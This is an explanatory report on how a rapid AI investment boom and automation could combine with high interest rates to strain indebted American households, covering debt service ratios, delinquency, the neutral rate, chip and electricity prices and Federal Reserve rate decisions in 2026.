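# Household debt and credit stress when automation is rapid and interest rates are high

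## The question and the terms it needs

Household debt is the money that people owe on mortgages, car loans, credit cards, student loans and other personal borrowing. *Americans are carrying a record $19.1 trillion in household debt* (Broderick, 2026) reported the US total in November 2026. Most households pay their debts out of wages, so a fall in wages or a rise in payments makes the same debt harder to carry. Artificial intelligence (AI) could bring both. Technology companies are spending and borrowing heavily to build data centres, the large computer halls on which AI systems run, so they compete with everyone else for savings, electricity, metals and memory chips. AI systems may also take over work that people now do for a living. The question is whether, if these things happen at once, many indebted households would struggle but still pay, or enough of them would stop paying to damage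 their lenders, the housing market and the wider economy.

In a hypothetical household, one partner processes claims for an insurance company and the other works in a school kitchen. Together they earn $7,000 a month after tax. They owe $1,500 a month on the mortgage, $450 on a car loan and a minimum of $150 on a credit card, for a total of $2,100. Food, power, fuel and other necessities cost $4,000, which leaves $900. Then the insurer introduces software that settles most claims and cuts the claims processor's hours, and the couple's income drops to $5,600. Necessities rise to $4,200. Their fixed-rate mortgage payment doesn't change, but their old car fails, the loan for its replacement costs more, and the credit card's interest rate rises. Their required debt payments reach $2,310, leaving them $910 short every month.

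Higher loan and grocery costs alone would have left the household with $490 to spare each month, while the pay cut alone would have left it $500 short. With all three, $5,000 in savings lasts between five and six months.

### From data centres to missed payments

Two separate routes led to that shortfall, one of which begins with investment. When companies want to invest much more and the supply of savings does not grow to match, interest rates rise. In *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), a research economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York explains that firms pay for chips, energy and reorganisation before AI makes them more productive, so costs can rise first and fall only later, if at all. Households then face higher bills, and they may also pay more on their loans, because central banks tend to raise interest rates when price rises spread.

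The other route begins with automation. An employer who can get a task done more cheaply by machine hires fewer people for it or pays them less, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls. Both routes strain household budgets. Debt payments and necessities take a larger share of a smaller income, households run down their savings, and some borrowers default. Lenders then take losses. If the losses are large, lenders may cut back on new loans, repossessed homes may lower the prices of other homes, and spending may fall even in places far from the first job losses.

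Any link between automation, high interest rates and credit stress can fail. A fixed-rate borrower's payments don't change when market rates move, at least until the next loan. AI may raise the pay of workers whose output it improves. A second earner or ample savings can keep a loan current through a long period of low income, and a lender with enough capital can absorb a year of heavy losses.

### High rates, real rates and tight money

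The interest rate in a loan contract is a nominal rate. The real interest rate is the nominal rate minus expected inflation, and it measures what borrowing costs in terms of goods. According to *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (Warsh, 2026), the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised its policy rate, the short-term rate it controls, to between 3.75 and 4 per cent in September 2026, when inflation was about 3.6 per cent. The real rate depends a good deal on whose inflation expectations one uses. Subtracting current inflation from the middle of the range gives a real rate of about 0.3 per cent, while subtracting the 2.3 per cent that Federal Reserve officials projected for 2027 gives about 1.6 per cent.

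Whether a given real rate is high also depends on the economy. The neutral rate, or r*, is the real short-term rate that neither stimulates nor slows activity. *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel* (Cook, 2026) describes it as the level that is consistent with maximum employment and does not add to inflation. Monetary conditions are tight when real rates are above neutral, or when credit is costly and hard to get. So rates can be high without conditions being tight. Suppose an investment boom lifts the neutral rate to 3 per cent while the real policy rate is 2 per cent. Monetary conditions are then loose for the economy as a whole, but a family still finds a car loan expensive.

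The usual real rate can also mislead borrowers. It subtracts inflation from the interest rate because inflation shrinks the value of a fixed debt, but this helps borrowers only if their pay keeps up with prices. If a loan charges 7 per cent interest and inflation is 4 per cent, the real rate is 3 per cent. A worker whose pay also rises by 4 per cent faces a rate close to that. If the worker's pay instead falls by 5 per cent, the gap between the interest rate and the growth of their income is 12 percentage points, and their groceries cost more as well.

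### The debt service ratio

The standard gauge of how heavily debt weighs on income is the debt service ratio. The Federal Reserve's *Household Debt Service and Financial Obligations Ratios* gives the definition, which as a percentage reads:

Debt service ratio = (required debt payments ÷ disposable income) × 100

For the couple, the sums are:

Before: $2,100 ÷ $7,000 = 30 per cent
After: $2,310 ÷ $5,600 = 41 per cent

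The ratio rises when payments rise or income falls. Higher payments alone would have raised it to 33 per cent, and lower income alone to 37.5 per cent. If payments rise by a fraction *p* and income falls by a fraction *y*, the ratio is multiplied by (1 + *p*) ÷ (1 − *y*). A 20 per cent fall in income therefore raises the ratio as much as a 25 per cent rise in payments. By lowering incomes, automation can raise the burden of debt even if interest rates do not change.

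*Introducing a Credit Bureau-Based Measure of U.S. Household Debt Service* (Ringo, 2024) explains that the Federal Reserve now calculates the numerator by adding up the monthly payment due on every loan in a sample of credit records. For credit cards, that is the minimum payment. For many mortgages, it includes property tax and insurance, which borrowers often pay through their mortgage company and which typically come to 1 to 2 per cent of the home's purchase price. A family's ratio can therefore rise when its insurer raises the premium, even if its interest rate is fixed. Payments due on loans in arrears also count, so the ratio does not fall merely because people have stopped paying. It does fall under forbearance, when a lender agrees to pause or reduce payments for a time. The older method, which estimated payments from total balances and average interest rates, missed the widespread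 forbearance on student loans during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The debt service ratio leaves out food and electricity, so the couple's extra $200 a month for necessities does not change it, though that $200 accounts for more than a fifth of their shortfall. The Federal Reserve defines a broader measure, the financial obligations ratio, which adds rent, car leases, home insurance and property tax but also leaves out groceries. If an AI boom hurts households mainly through the price of electricity and food, the debt service ratio will understate the damage until loans go unpaid.

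### Delinquency, default and crisis

A borrower who is behind on a payment is delinquent. The New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026) sorts delinquent loans into those 30 to 59, 60 to 89, 90 to 119, and 120 or more days late. A delinquency counts as serious at 90 days. A last category, "severely derogatory", covers late loans on which the lender has also reported a repossession, a foreclosure (the legal process of taking back a mortgaged home) or a charge-off (writing the loan off as a bad debt).

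Default is a lasting failure to pay, and it can end in any of those three outcomes. Lenders set different thresholds for default. For American federal student loans, the threshold is at least 270 days of missed payments, according to Federal Student Aid's *Student Loan Default and Collections*. Someone who misses a card payment in March and catches up in April has been delinquent but has not defaulted. The difference matters for the economy because a late payment costs the lender little if it eventually arrives, while a default can cost the lender much of the loan.

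The loss from a default depends on how much the lender can recover. If the couple owe $300,000 on a house that would sell for $330,000, they can sell it, repay the mortgage and keep $30,000, less the costs of the sale. If the house would sell for only $260,000, they have negative equity, meaning they owe more than it is worth, and a default leaves someone with a loss of at least $40,000.

Credit stress is a rise in missed payments and in the share of income going to debt, without large losses to lenders or a fall in total spending. It can still be widespread and painful. The couple may give up holidays, borrow from relatives and pay their credit card late four times in a year while their lenders lose almost nothing. A household debt crisis requires defaults large enough to damage lenders, house prices and spending across the economy. A modest level of delinquency can exist without either.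 About 5 per cent of American household debt was in some form of trouble in the third quarter of 2026, which Derby (2026) described in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* as consistent with conditions before the pandemic and well below the levels of the financial crisis.

### Two scenarios with opposite interest rates

People who worry about AI and debt may have either of two economies in mind, and interest rates fall in one and rise in the other. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) explains both in terms of productivity. In the economy with lower rates, AI allows companies to produce far more with the same resources, so output can grow without pushing up prices. In some versions AI mainly replaces workers, who then spend less, and weak spending gives the central bank a reason to cut rates. *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor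 Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) sketches a "jobless boom" of this kind, in which the economy becomes vastly more productive and a large share of the population can no longer find work. In the best-known fictional treatment, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (CitriniResearch, 2026), the interest rate on ten-year government bonds drops from 4.3 to 3.2 per cent as investors come to expect weaker consumption. Borrowers in such an economy lose income, but payments on floating-rate debt, whose interest rate moves with the market, also fall, and those who still have steady pay can replace an old mortgage with a cheaper one.

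In Horwich's other story the demand that comes with growth outweighs the extra supply. Investment continues, consumption rises, and real interest rates go up.

This scenario combines the weak wages of the first story with the high rates of the second. Data-centre construction and spending by the companies' owners keep demand and inflation up, while workers in exposed jobs earn less. The combination may not last, because workers who earn less spend less, and lower spending tends to bring rates down. Suppose displaced workers cut their spending by $100 billion a year. If companies and shareholders spend $150 billion more, total spending still rises and the central bank sees no need to cut rates. If they spend only $50 billion more, total spending falls and the high-rate scenario starts turning into the falling-rate one.

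Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gives a reason the central bank might not cut interest rates even as unemployment climbs. Rising unemployment is usually a sign of slack, meaning idle workers whom more spending would put back to work, but in a productivity boom it may not be. In that case, lower rates would add to inflation without bringing back the claims processor's old job. Cook also expects that the neutral rate could fall later, once the productivity gains arrive or if a larger share of income goes to the well-off. Liberty Street Economics makes a related point about saving: if the workers who gain from AI save more of their earnings than the workers it displaces, consumption will be weaker than the productivity figures suggest. The combination of high rates and falling wages may therefore be a temporary phase of the transition.

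### What has to coincide

This scenario requires the boom and the job losses to overlap, and even a temporary overlap can do lasting harm to someone with monthly loan payments. Liberty Street Economics distinguishes a one-time step up in what the economy can produce, which raises the neutral rate only during the transition, from a lasting acceleration of growth, which raises it permanently. If AI brings only the step, the dangerous period lasts roughly as long as the transition, and workers who lose their jobs years afterwards will probably face lower rates. AI also has to be good enough to replace people while companies are still racing to build more of it. In another of Barr's scenarios, progress stalls, investment may stop abruptly, and the main risk shifts from the labour market to the financial sector. That could also be a serious crisis, but with a different cause.

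For lost income to cause credit stress, the people who lose it must also owe money. Suppose the couple's neighbours earn the same $7,000 a month and have no debt. The two households' combined debt service ratio is 15 per cent, and it rises to 16.7 per cent if either household loses $1,400 a month. The lender's risk rises only if the couple lose the income, because the neighbours have no loan to miss a payment on. The couple's own ratio would then rise from 30 to 37.5 per cent. The official national ratio can't show this difference either, because the credit records that Ringo uses do not track individual incomes, so the ratio divides everybody's payments by everybody's income.

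Finally, help has to be absent or late. It could come from liquid savings (cash and deposits a household can use at once), unemployment benefit, forbearance, a new job or a cut in interest rates. Each works only if it reaches the right borrower in time. A rate cut does not lower the payment on a fixed-rate mortgage unless the owner refinances, and a lender may refuse a new loan to someone whose hours have just fallen. The couple's savings run out in the sixth month. If they stop paying the mortgage then, they are seriously delinquent by about the ninth month, and they are already three or four payments behind if support begins in the tenth. The same support in the third month might have kept them from missing any payments.

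## How an AI investment boom can raise interest rates

An AI investment boom can push up interest rates, including those on new car loans, by raising the neutral rate. This can happen in two ways. Companies that build data centres compete with other borrowers for the same savings, and people who expect AI to make them richer save less in the meantime.

### Competition for saving

Suppose households, companies and foreign investors supply $5 trillion of saving a year, and borrowers use all of it. Technology companies then decide to invest another $300 billion. At the old interest rate, borrowers now want more than savers offer, so the rate rises until more saving or less borrowing by others closes the gap. If the higher rate draws out $100 billion of new saving, other borrowers must spend $200 billion less on building houses, shops and factories. The rate rises only a little if those borrowers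 readily cut back as it rises, or if plenty of money comes in from abroad.

AI firms are seeking large sums, though firms in some earlier booms sought more. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), puts American spending on data centres and on factories for chips and other computing equipment at about 1 per cent of GDP in mid-2025. Total investment in information technology, including software, was 5 per cent of GDP, above its peak in the dot-com boom of 2000. But the increase due to AI was about as big as the shale oil boom of the mid-2010s and half as big as the rise in technology investment during the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom and Australia's mining boom were each more than five times as large relative to the economy.

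According to Horwich, the five largest investors in data centres (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent $200 billion in 2024 and are on course for nearly $1 trillion by 2027. That would equal about a fifth of total private investment in the United States, which is about $5.5 trillion a year. The companies' actual share of American investment is somewhat smaller because some of their money goes into data centres abroad.

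These companies used to pay for most of their investment out of profits, but they now borrow much more. *AI and the global economy*, a later BIS bulletin (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI firms raised $243 billion by selling bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Their share of all bonds sold by non-financial companies rose from about 4 to 8 per cent. AI firms also borrow from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. The funds' loans to AI-related firms have grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion in about a decade, and the January bulletin estimates that they could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

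The turn to debt matters less for the neutral rate than one might expect, because a $10 billion data centre uses up $10 billion of saving whether the company borrows or spends its own cash. Cash spent on the data centre can no longer be lent or paid out to shareholders, who might have bought bonds with it. With debt, however, lenders bear some of the loss if the data centre earns too little. The funds don't seem to charge AI firms much for extra risk. On average, they lend to AI firms at 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate and to other firms at 6.1.

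### What happened to housing

If AI firms need so much saving, total investment should have risen sharply unless other investment fell. Horwich finds that American private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. Data-centre spending rose, but housing investment fell as a share of the economy, and other construction fell to a lesser extent. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis conclude that the AI boom's effect on interest rates has been moderate so far, because weakness in housing offsets much of the boom.

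It isn't clear why housing shrank. Builders may have cut back for reasons unrelated to AI, which would have freed saving for data centres without raising interest rates. But if AI firms priced builders out by pushing up the cost of loans, steel and construction work, then higher rates helped keep the total flat, as one would expect from the $5 trillion example. Horwich gives more weight to the first explanation, because interest rates were already high from the fight against inflation, and that alone holds back homebuilding. Horwich also notes that data centres raise the price of building materials and may draw in money that would otherwise have gone into housing. If homebuilding recovers while the AI boom continues, the two will compete more directly and put more upward pressure on rates.

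The July BIS bulletin, however, infers that business investment has not come at the expense of housing or public works in countries that score well on an index of readiness for AI. Since late 2023, business investment has grown faster in those countries than in others, and total investment is also higher there as a share of GDP. This comparison can't show whether the same is true in the United States, because the index measures how ready a country is to use AI, not how much it spends on data centres, and countries that score well differ from the rest in many other ways.

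### Expecting to be richer

The second route begins with households. Someone who expects to earn far more in ten years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Economists express this in a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ (rho) is impatience, the return people would want for waiting a year even if their consumption never changed. γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they grow richer. If γ is 1, a person who consumes 1 per cent more values an extra dollar about 1 per cent less.

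The formula follows from one person's decision about whether to save a dollar for a year. By the time they spend it, the dollar is worth ρ per cent less to them because they had to wait, and a further γg per cent less because they are richer. They will save it only if the interest makes up for both. With ρ at 1 per cent and γ at 1, a rise in growth from 2 to 4 per cent gives:

Before: 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3%
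After: 1% + (1 × 4%) = 5%

At the old rate of 3 per cent, everyone would now like to spend some of their future income early. They can't all borrow at once, so the rate rises to 5 per cent, where people are again content to wait. The size of the increase depends heavily on γ. If γ is 0.5, the rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent, and if γ is 2, it rises from 5 to 9 per cent. Economists commonly use values of γ from 0.5 to 5.

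Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, applied the rule to AI as transformative as the industrial revolution, which they took to mean growth of more than 30 per cent a year. At the values above, such growth implies a real interest rate of 31 per cent. They argue that AI likely to wipe out humanity would also raise interest rates, because people who doubt they have a future have less reason to save. The risk of extinction raises ρ in the formula.

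They also checked whether growth and interest rates move together in practice. Their best data came from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields are real rates. They compared changes in ten-year real rates with changes in forecasters' expectations of growth over the next ten years, using surveys that covered 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates between 0.2 and 1 point. On that evidence, the rise in growth from 2 to 4 per cent would add about one point to the real rate, not two. Changes in expected growth accounted for no more than a tenth of the variation in rates, and in the 2023 draft they had not finished a test meant to show that growth expectations cause rates to change.

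In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the same argument in reverse, inferring from low real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years that investors either thought such AI was decades away or were badly mistaken. This inference works only if the Ramsey rule captures what mainly moves rates, and there is reason to doubt this because the rule explains only a small share of their variation. Rates did move in the direction the rule predicts during the last technology boom. Klein, who writes the economics newsletter The Overshoot, notes that real rates rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s.

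Ordinary households don't seem to be planning around AI. Alisdair McKay, one of the Minneapolis economists, doubts that many people who hear of a richer economy expect to become richer themselves. But shareholders are already richer, because the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 80 per cent between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and late July 2026. McKay reckons that people spend about 3 cents a year out of each extra dollar of stock wealth, which would add between 0.5 and 1 per cent of GDP to consumption. The richest tenth of households own almost 90 per cent of the shares, so the claims processor and the kitchen worker get little of this money but face the higher interest rates it helps to cause. A fall in share prices would reverse the effect. At 3 cents on the dollar, a loss of $5 trillion would cut spending by $150 billion a year.

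### Testing the explanation on bond prices

Most estimates of the American neutral rate, or r*, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, investigated which kind of news was responsible. They estimated r* for each trading day from US government bond prices. Their measure is the average real short-term rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead, after removing the extra return they want for holding long-term bonds. They ran four models because any one could be wrong.

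They then listed 52 dates with news about government budgets, such as surprise deals in Congress, election results and official estimates of what a bill would cost, and 26 dates when major AI models were released, from ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. They also used the dates of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. For each kind of event, they added up the changes in r* from the day before to the day after. If AI news had driven the increase, the days around AI releases should account for most of it.

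| Days counted | Average change in r* (percentage points) | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 | +0.96 to +1.47 |
| Around budget news | +0.23 | +0.17 to +0.34 |
| Around AI releases | −0.28 | −0.35 to −0.23 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.06 |

The changes are measured from each model's low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. Budget news accounts for about a fifth of the rise in the neutral rate, and Christensen and Rudebusch think that share is probably too high because they included events generously. The neutral rate fell around AI releases, and the fall was statistically significant in three of the four models, though in two of those only by a lenient standard. The rise on days with none of these events was larger than the total rise. The paper ends with a call for research on global causes, since the neutral rate seems to have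 risen in many countries.

Andrews and Farboodi had already found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that long-term government and corporate bond yields typically fell around AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. So the evidence is fairly consistent that news of better AI has not raised long-term rates. This counts against the second route, in which people expect to be richer and save less.

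The study is much less informative about competition for saving. A technology company that decides to double its building budget usually announces this with its quarterly results, and the study's list of dates doesn't include those. The study also ends in September 2025, when data-centre spending was still far below what the companies plan for 2027. But most of the rise in r* came between 2021 and 2023, before the boom was large, so AI investment can't be the main reason the neutral rate is higher than in 2020, though it could be pushing the rate up now. When the University of Chicago's Clark Center polled 45 economists in early 2026, few expected much of an effect in either direction. Almost 60 per cent thought AI would lower the neutral rate by less than 0.2 percentage points over two years, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

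### Workers who save out of fear

The Ramsey rule in its simple form assumes that people know how fast their consumption will grow. Chow and colleagues also give a version with uncertainty:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²V

*V* is the variance of consumption growth, a measure of how far growth might differ from what people expect. The new term has a minus sign because people who face more risk save more as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate.

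For the economy as a whole, this term is usually tiny. With γ at 1, the typical surprise in yearly consumption growth would have to be about 20 percentage points to cancel the two points that faster growth adds. A rich country's total consumption rarely swings that much, but a single household's easily can. The couple in the example lost a fifth of their income when the insurer cut one partner's hours. In models with this kind of personal risk, the interest rate depends on whoever is most eager to save. A worker who expects the economy to boom and also expects to be replaced may well save more, and if enough workers do, rates can stay low through a period of rapid growth.

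In an extreme case modelled by Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year. The interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero, whereas the simple rule, with the values used above, would put it at 12 per cent. The extra return investors require for holding shares rises from 6 per cent to more than 20 per cent.

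American households were not yet behaving this way in the summer of 2026. Horwich reports that the personal saving rate had been falling since AI became widely known and was close to its historical low. People may be less afraid than surveys suggest, or they may be afraid but have nothing left to save after paying their bills. In the second case, their fear does little to lower interest rates, and they enter the transition without a financial cushion.

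### Rich savers and indebted borrowers

AI can also lower interest rates if it raises profits at the expense of wages, because income then moves from people who spend most of what they earn to people who save much of it. *Indebted Demand* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2021) models what happens when savers lend that money to everyone else, based on the observation that the two groups save different shares of any lasting increase in income.

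Suppose $100 billion a year shifts from workers, who spend 95 cents of each dollar, to shareholders, who spend 60 cents. Workers cut their spending by $95 billion and shareholders add $60 billion, so total spending falls by $35 billion. The shareholders' extra saving pushes interest rates down, and cheaper credit encourages workers to borrow. If they borrow and spend $35 billion a year, total spending returns to its original level, and the economy looks healthy for a while.

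But the debt grows, and after ten years the workers owe $350 billion. At 5 per cent interest, they pay the shareholders $17.5 billion a year. The workers would have spent 95 cents of each of those dollars, while the shareholders spend 60, so the payments reduce yearly demand by about another $6 billion. This is "indebted demand", in which large debts reduce spending by moving income from borrowers to savers. The neutral rate has to fall further to keep everyone employed, and the lower rate encourages more borrowing.

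A central bank that cuts rates to revive spending therefore causes a boom now but weaker demand later. Mian and colleagues argue that once debts are large enough, the economy falls into a "debt trap", in which interest rates are about as low as they can go and spending is still too weak. To escape it, they suggest redistribution or policies that address the causes of high inequality.

An economy can go through the investment boom as well as both stages of this argument. While companies are building, they may use everything that rich shareholders save, which keeps rates high. When building slows, shareholders keep saving but companies need less of the money, so rates fall. Households that borrowed to make up for lost wages then get cheaper credit, but only after years of paying high rates on a growing debt.

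### When rates rise and when they fall

The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) combines several of these forces in one model, with capital owners who save more and workers who spend more. If AI raises productivity, whether by a limited amount or explosively, new investment earns more and the neutral rate rises. In another scenario, workers lose so much income that firms run short of customers. Automating further tasks becomes unprofitable, investment stalls, and the neutral rate, after rising at first, falls below its pre-AI level. The outcome depends on three things nobody yet knows: how much AI firms' profits rely on consumer spending, how quickly competition reduces those profits, and how soon chips and data centres become obsolete.

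Interest rates are most likely to rise while AI firms are building data centres quickly, other borrowers do not reduce their borrowing, and the people who gain from AI spend their gains. Foreign savers could limit the increase by sending more money to the United States. Rates are more likely to fall once construction slows, or if fear and inequality raise saving by more than the amount invested in data centres.

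### Why mortgage rates can go their own way

A rise in the neutral rate affects some loans more than others. The typical American mortgage has a rate fixed for 30 years, which lenders base more on long-term bond yields than on the policy rate. The yield on a ten-year government bond is the average policy rate that investors expect over the ten years plus the term premium, which is the extra return they want for tying up their money and bearing the risk that their forecast is wrong.

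If investors expect an average policy rate of 3.5 per cent and want a premium of 0.7 points, the ten-year yield is 4.2 per cent. If the central bank then cuts its rate by one point and investors expect it to reverse the cut after two years, the ten-year average falls by only 0.2 points. If worries about government debt raise the premium by 0.5 points at the same time, the yield rises to 4.5 per cent, and new mortgages cost more than they did before the cut.

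Between 2020 and 2025, the ten-year yield rose by a total of 0.65 percentage points around the budget news that Christensen and Rudebusch examined, while r* rose by only about 0.18, although neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the spring of 2026, after the war in Iran cut off oil supplies, the BIS attributed a rise in long-term yields to expectations of higher policy rates and concern about government finances. Real short-term rates fell over the same months because expected inflation rose more than nominal rates.

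AI could instead raise short-term rates more than long-term ones. PIMCO, a large bond investor, estimates that a lower term premium explains about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases. One possible reason is that faster growth would raise tax revenue more than government spending, making government bonds safer to hold. An AI boom might then force the central bank to raise its policy rate while long-term yields hardly moved. The couple would pay more on their credit card, but a neighbour taking out a new fixed-rate mortgage might pay little more.

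## How the boom raises prices and how central banks respond

Central banks raise their policy rates mainly to bring inflation down, and in 2026 data centre construction added to American inflation. Its effect on memory chip prices was large. Its effect on electricity and copper prices is harder to measure, though electricity matters far more to a household that is short of money.

### Memory chips

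AI systems keep the data they are working on in memory chips, and larger systems need more of them. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that feeds AI processors, as a growing constraint on larger models. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70 per cent of the world's DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones, and make most of the high-bandwidth type. New chip factories take years to build, so when data centres order more memory than existing factories can make, laptop makers have to bid against technology companies for it, and the price rises until some buyers give up.

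Prices for many of the things that go into a data centre rose at record rates in 2026. The figures below come from *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, and *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (Charles Schwab, 2026), a broker's summary of official data.

| Item | Rise over a year | Month in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
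| Computer storage devices (producer price) | 32% | June | Charles Schwab |
| Chips and other electronic components (producer price) | 26% | April | O'Trakoun |
| Computer software and accessories (consumer price) | 17% | June | Charles Schwab |
| Application software (producer price) | 8.5% | May | O'Trakoun |
| Computers and related equipment (producer price) | 7.8% | February | O'Trakoun |
| Engineering work on power and utility projects (producer price) | 7.3% | May | O'Trakoun |

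Manufacturers have passed some of their higher costs on to households. In June, Apple raised the prices of its MacBooks and iPads by 17 to 25 per cent, citing demand for memory and storage. Microsoft raised Xbox prices by about 25 per cent for similar reasons, according to Madison365. Computers usually get cheaper each year, which slightly lowers overall inflation, but the boom has removed that effect.

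The effect on total household spending is much smaller. Computer software and accessories make up just over 1 per cent of consumer spending, and O'Trakoun calculates that they added slightly more than 0.15 percentage points to inflation in the year to May. That may be too high because the official index does not adjust software prices for quality. If a publisher adds AI features and charges more, the index may count the whole increase as inflation. The category also includes blank storage such as flash drives, which Horwich notes may account for about a quarter of the category's rise between November 2025 and March 2026. That quarter reflects the chip shortage fairly directly, but the rest is harder to interpret.

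### Electricity and copper

An electricity bill covers the cost of generating power and the cost of delivering it, and data centres can raise both. In regions with a wholesale market, the most expensive power station needed in a given hour sets the price for all of them. Suppose stations charging up to $40 a megawatt-hour can meet normal demand, but a new cluster of data centres requires a $60 station to run as well. All the power sold in that hour now costs $60 a megawatt-hour, including what households use. Utilities buy much of their power in advance, so bills may take a year or more to rise.

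Delivery costs rise when utilities build lines and substations for data centres, and regulators decide how much of the cost other customers pay. The equipment is also getting more expensive. O'Trakoun finds that the price of switchgear, which controls and protects power circuits, was rising at a double-digit annual rate, close to its pace during the pandemic shortages.

Federal Reserve officials think strong demand for AI infrastructure is keeping upward pressure on electricity prices, according to minutes of their June meeting quoted by the research firm MacroMicro. Cook listed electricity and water among the things the boom was making more expensive, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). But neither Horwich nor O'Trakoun estimates how much data centres add to a household's bill, and a national average would hide large differences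 between a town next to a new data centre and a region that has none.

Electricity bills would have risen even without AI, because utilities need to replace old lines and the war in Iran has raised energy prices. Suppose a family pays $160 a month, half for power and half for delivery. If data centres raise the price of power by 10 per cent, the bill goes up by $8. If the utility raises delivery charges by 10 per cent to replace old poles and wires, the bill goes up by another $8. The family sees a single increase of $16, half of it caused by AI.

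Higher copper prices reach households more slowly. Data centres use copper in cables, transformers and cooling equipment, and the power lines that supply them contain more. Horwich reports that data-centre construction is pushing up the price of steel, and thinks higher metal prices could raise costs for many other businesses, but gives no figure for copper. AI's effect on the world copper price is hard to isolate because the price also depends on mines, tariffs and demand from electric cars. Families pay for copper mainly as part of something else, such as a new house, an appliance or a transformer that their utility has to replace. If a $400,000 house contains $2,000 worth of copper, a 30 per cent rise in the copper price adds $600, or 0.15 per cent, to the cost of building it.

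### How much of the inflation comes from AI

Inflation was too high before the AI boom had much effect on prices. In a February speech published by the BIS, Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, put inflation at 3 per cent, about the same as a year earlier, and blamed tariffs for much of the recent rise in goods prices. The war in Iran began at the end of that month. By September, Federal Reserve officials expected inflation of 3.7 per cent for 2026, according to *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* (Irwin, 2026). These figures use the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Federal Reserve prefers. The better-known consumer price index (CPI) often differs, and showed inflation of only 2.4 per cent in early 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

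Inflation of 3.7 per cent is 1.7 points above the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent target. About one point of that excess predates the war. Software and accessories, the part of consumer spending where AI's influence is easiest to see, account for less than a tenth of the excess, even if AI caused their whole price rise. Officials expected core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to be 3.4 per cent, so food and energy directly explain only about 0.3 points, although higher fuel prices also raise other prices, such as air fares and delivery charges.

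The couple from the insurance company and the school kitchen spent $4,000 a month at current prices for necessities. If those prices rise by 3.7 per cent over a year, they will pay $148 more a month for the same purchases, compared with $80 more if inflation were at the 2 per cent target. AI's most visible contribution, 0.15 percentage points, accounts for $6 of the $68 difference.

AI's full effect is probably larger, because the $6 leaves out electricity, construction wages and extra spending by people whose technology shares have gone up. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that price rises for data-centre inputs and software were already large enough to raise overall inflation. But inflation has also spread to more goods and services than a chip shortage could explain. In August, Warsh, the Federal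 Reserve's chairman, said that 54 per cent of the 199 categories in the PCE index had risen by more than 3 per cent in a year, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*.

### Why dearer necessities hurt poorer borrowers most

A household can't go long without heating and light, though it can delay buying a laptop. Poorer families also spend a larger share of their income on energy, because even a small flat needs a fridge and a heater. Suppose one household earns $2,500 a month and spends $200 on energy, or 8 per cent, while another earns $10,000 and spends $350, or 3.5 per cent. A 15 per cent rise in energy prices would cost the poorer household $30, or 1.2 per cent of its income, and the richer one about $53, or 0.5 per cent.

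The difference is greater still for people in debt. If the poorer household has $60 a month left after its loan payments and other bills, the increase takes half of it. The household may then fall behind on either its credit card or its power bill. Household debt statistics include only the late card payments, so a rise in unpaid power bills could be a sign of trouble before loan delinquencies increase.

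The price rises that hurt these borrowers most in 2026 came more from the war than from AI. In June, Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, attributed the increases in food and energy prices to the war (Saphir, 2026, *Fed's Daly says AI is not for now driving inflation*). AI had a bigger effect on the prices of things that families can more easily do without. That could change if data centres start to account for more of the increase in electricity bills.

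### From waiting to raising rates

The Federal Reserve held its policy rate between 3.50 and 3.75 per cent for the first half of 2026. In July three members of its rate-setting committee, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, voted for an increase and lost 9–3. On 16 September the committee voted unanimously to raise the range to 3.75–4.00 per cent, its first increase since 2023. Of the 18 officials who submitted forecasts, 12 expected one more increase before the end of the year and four expected two.

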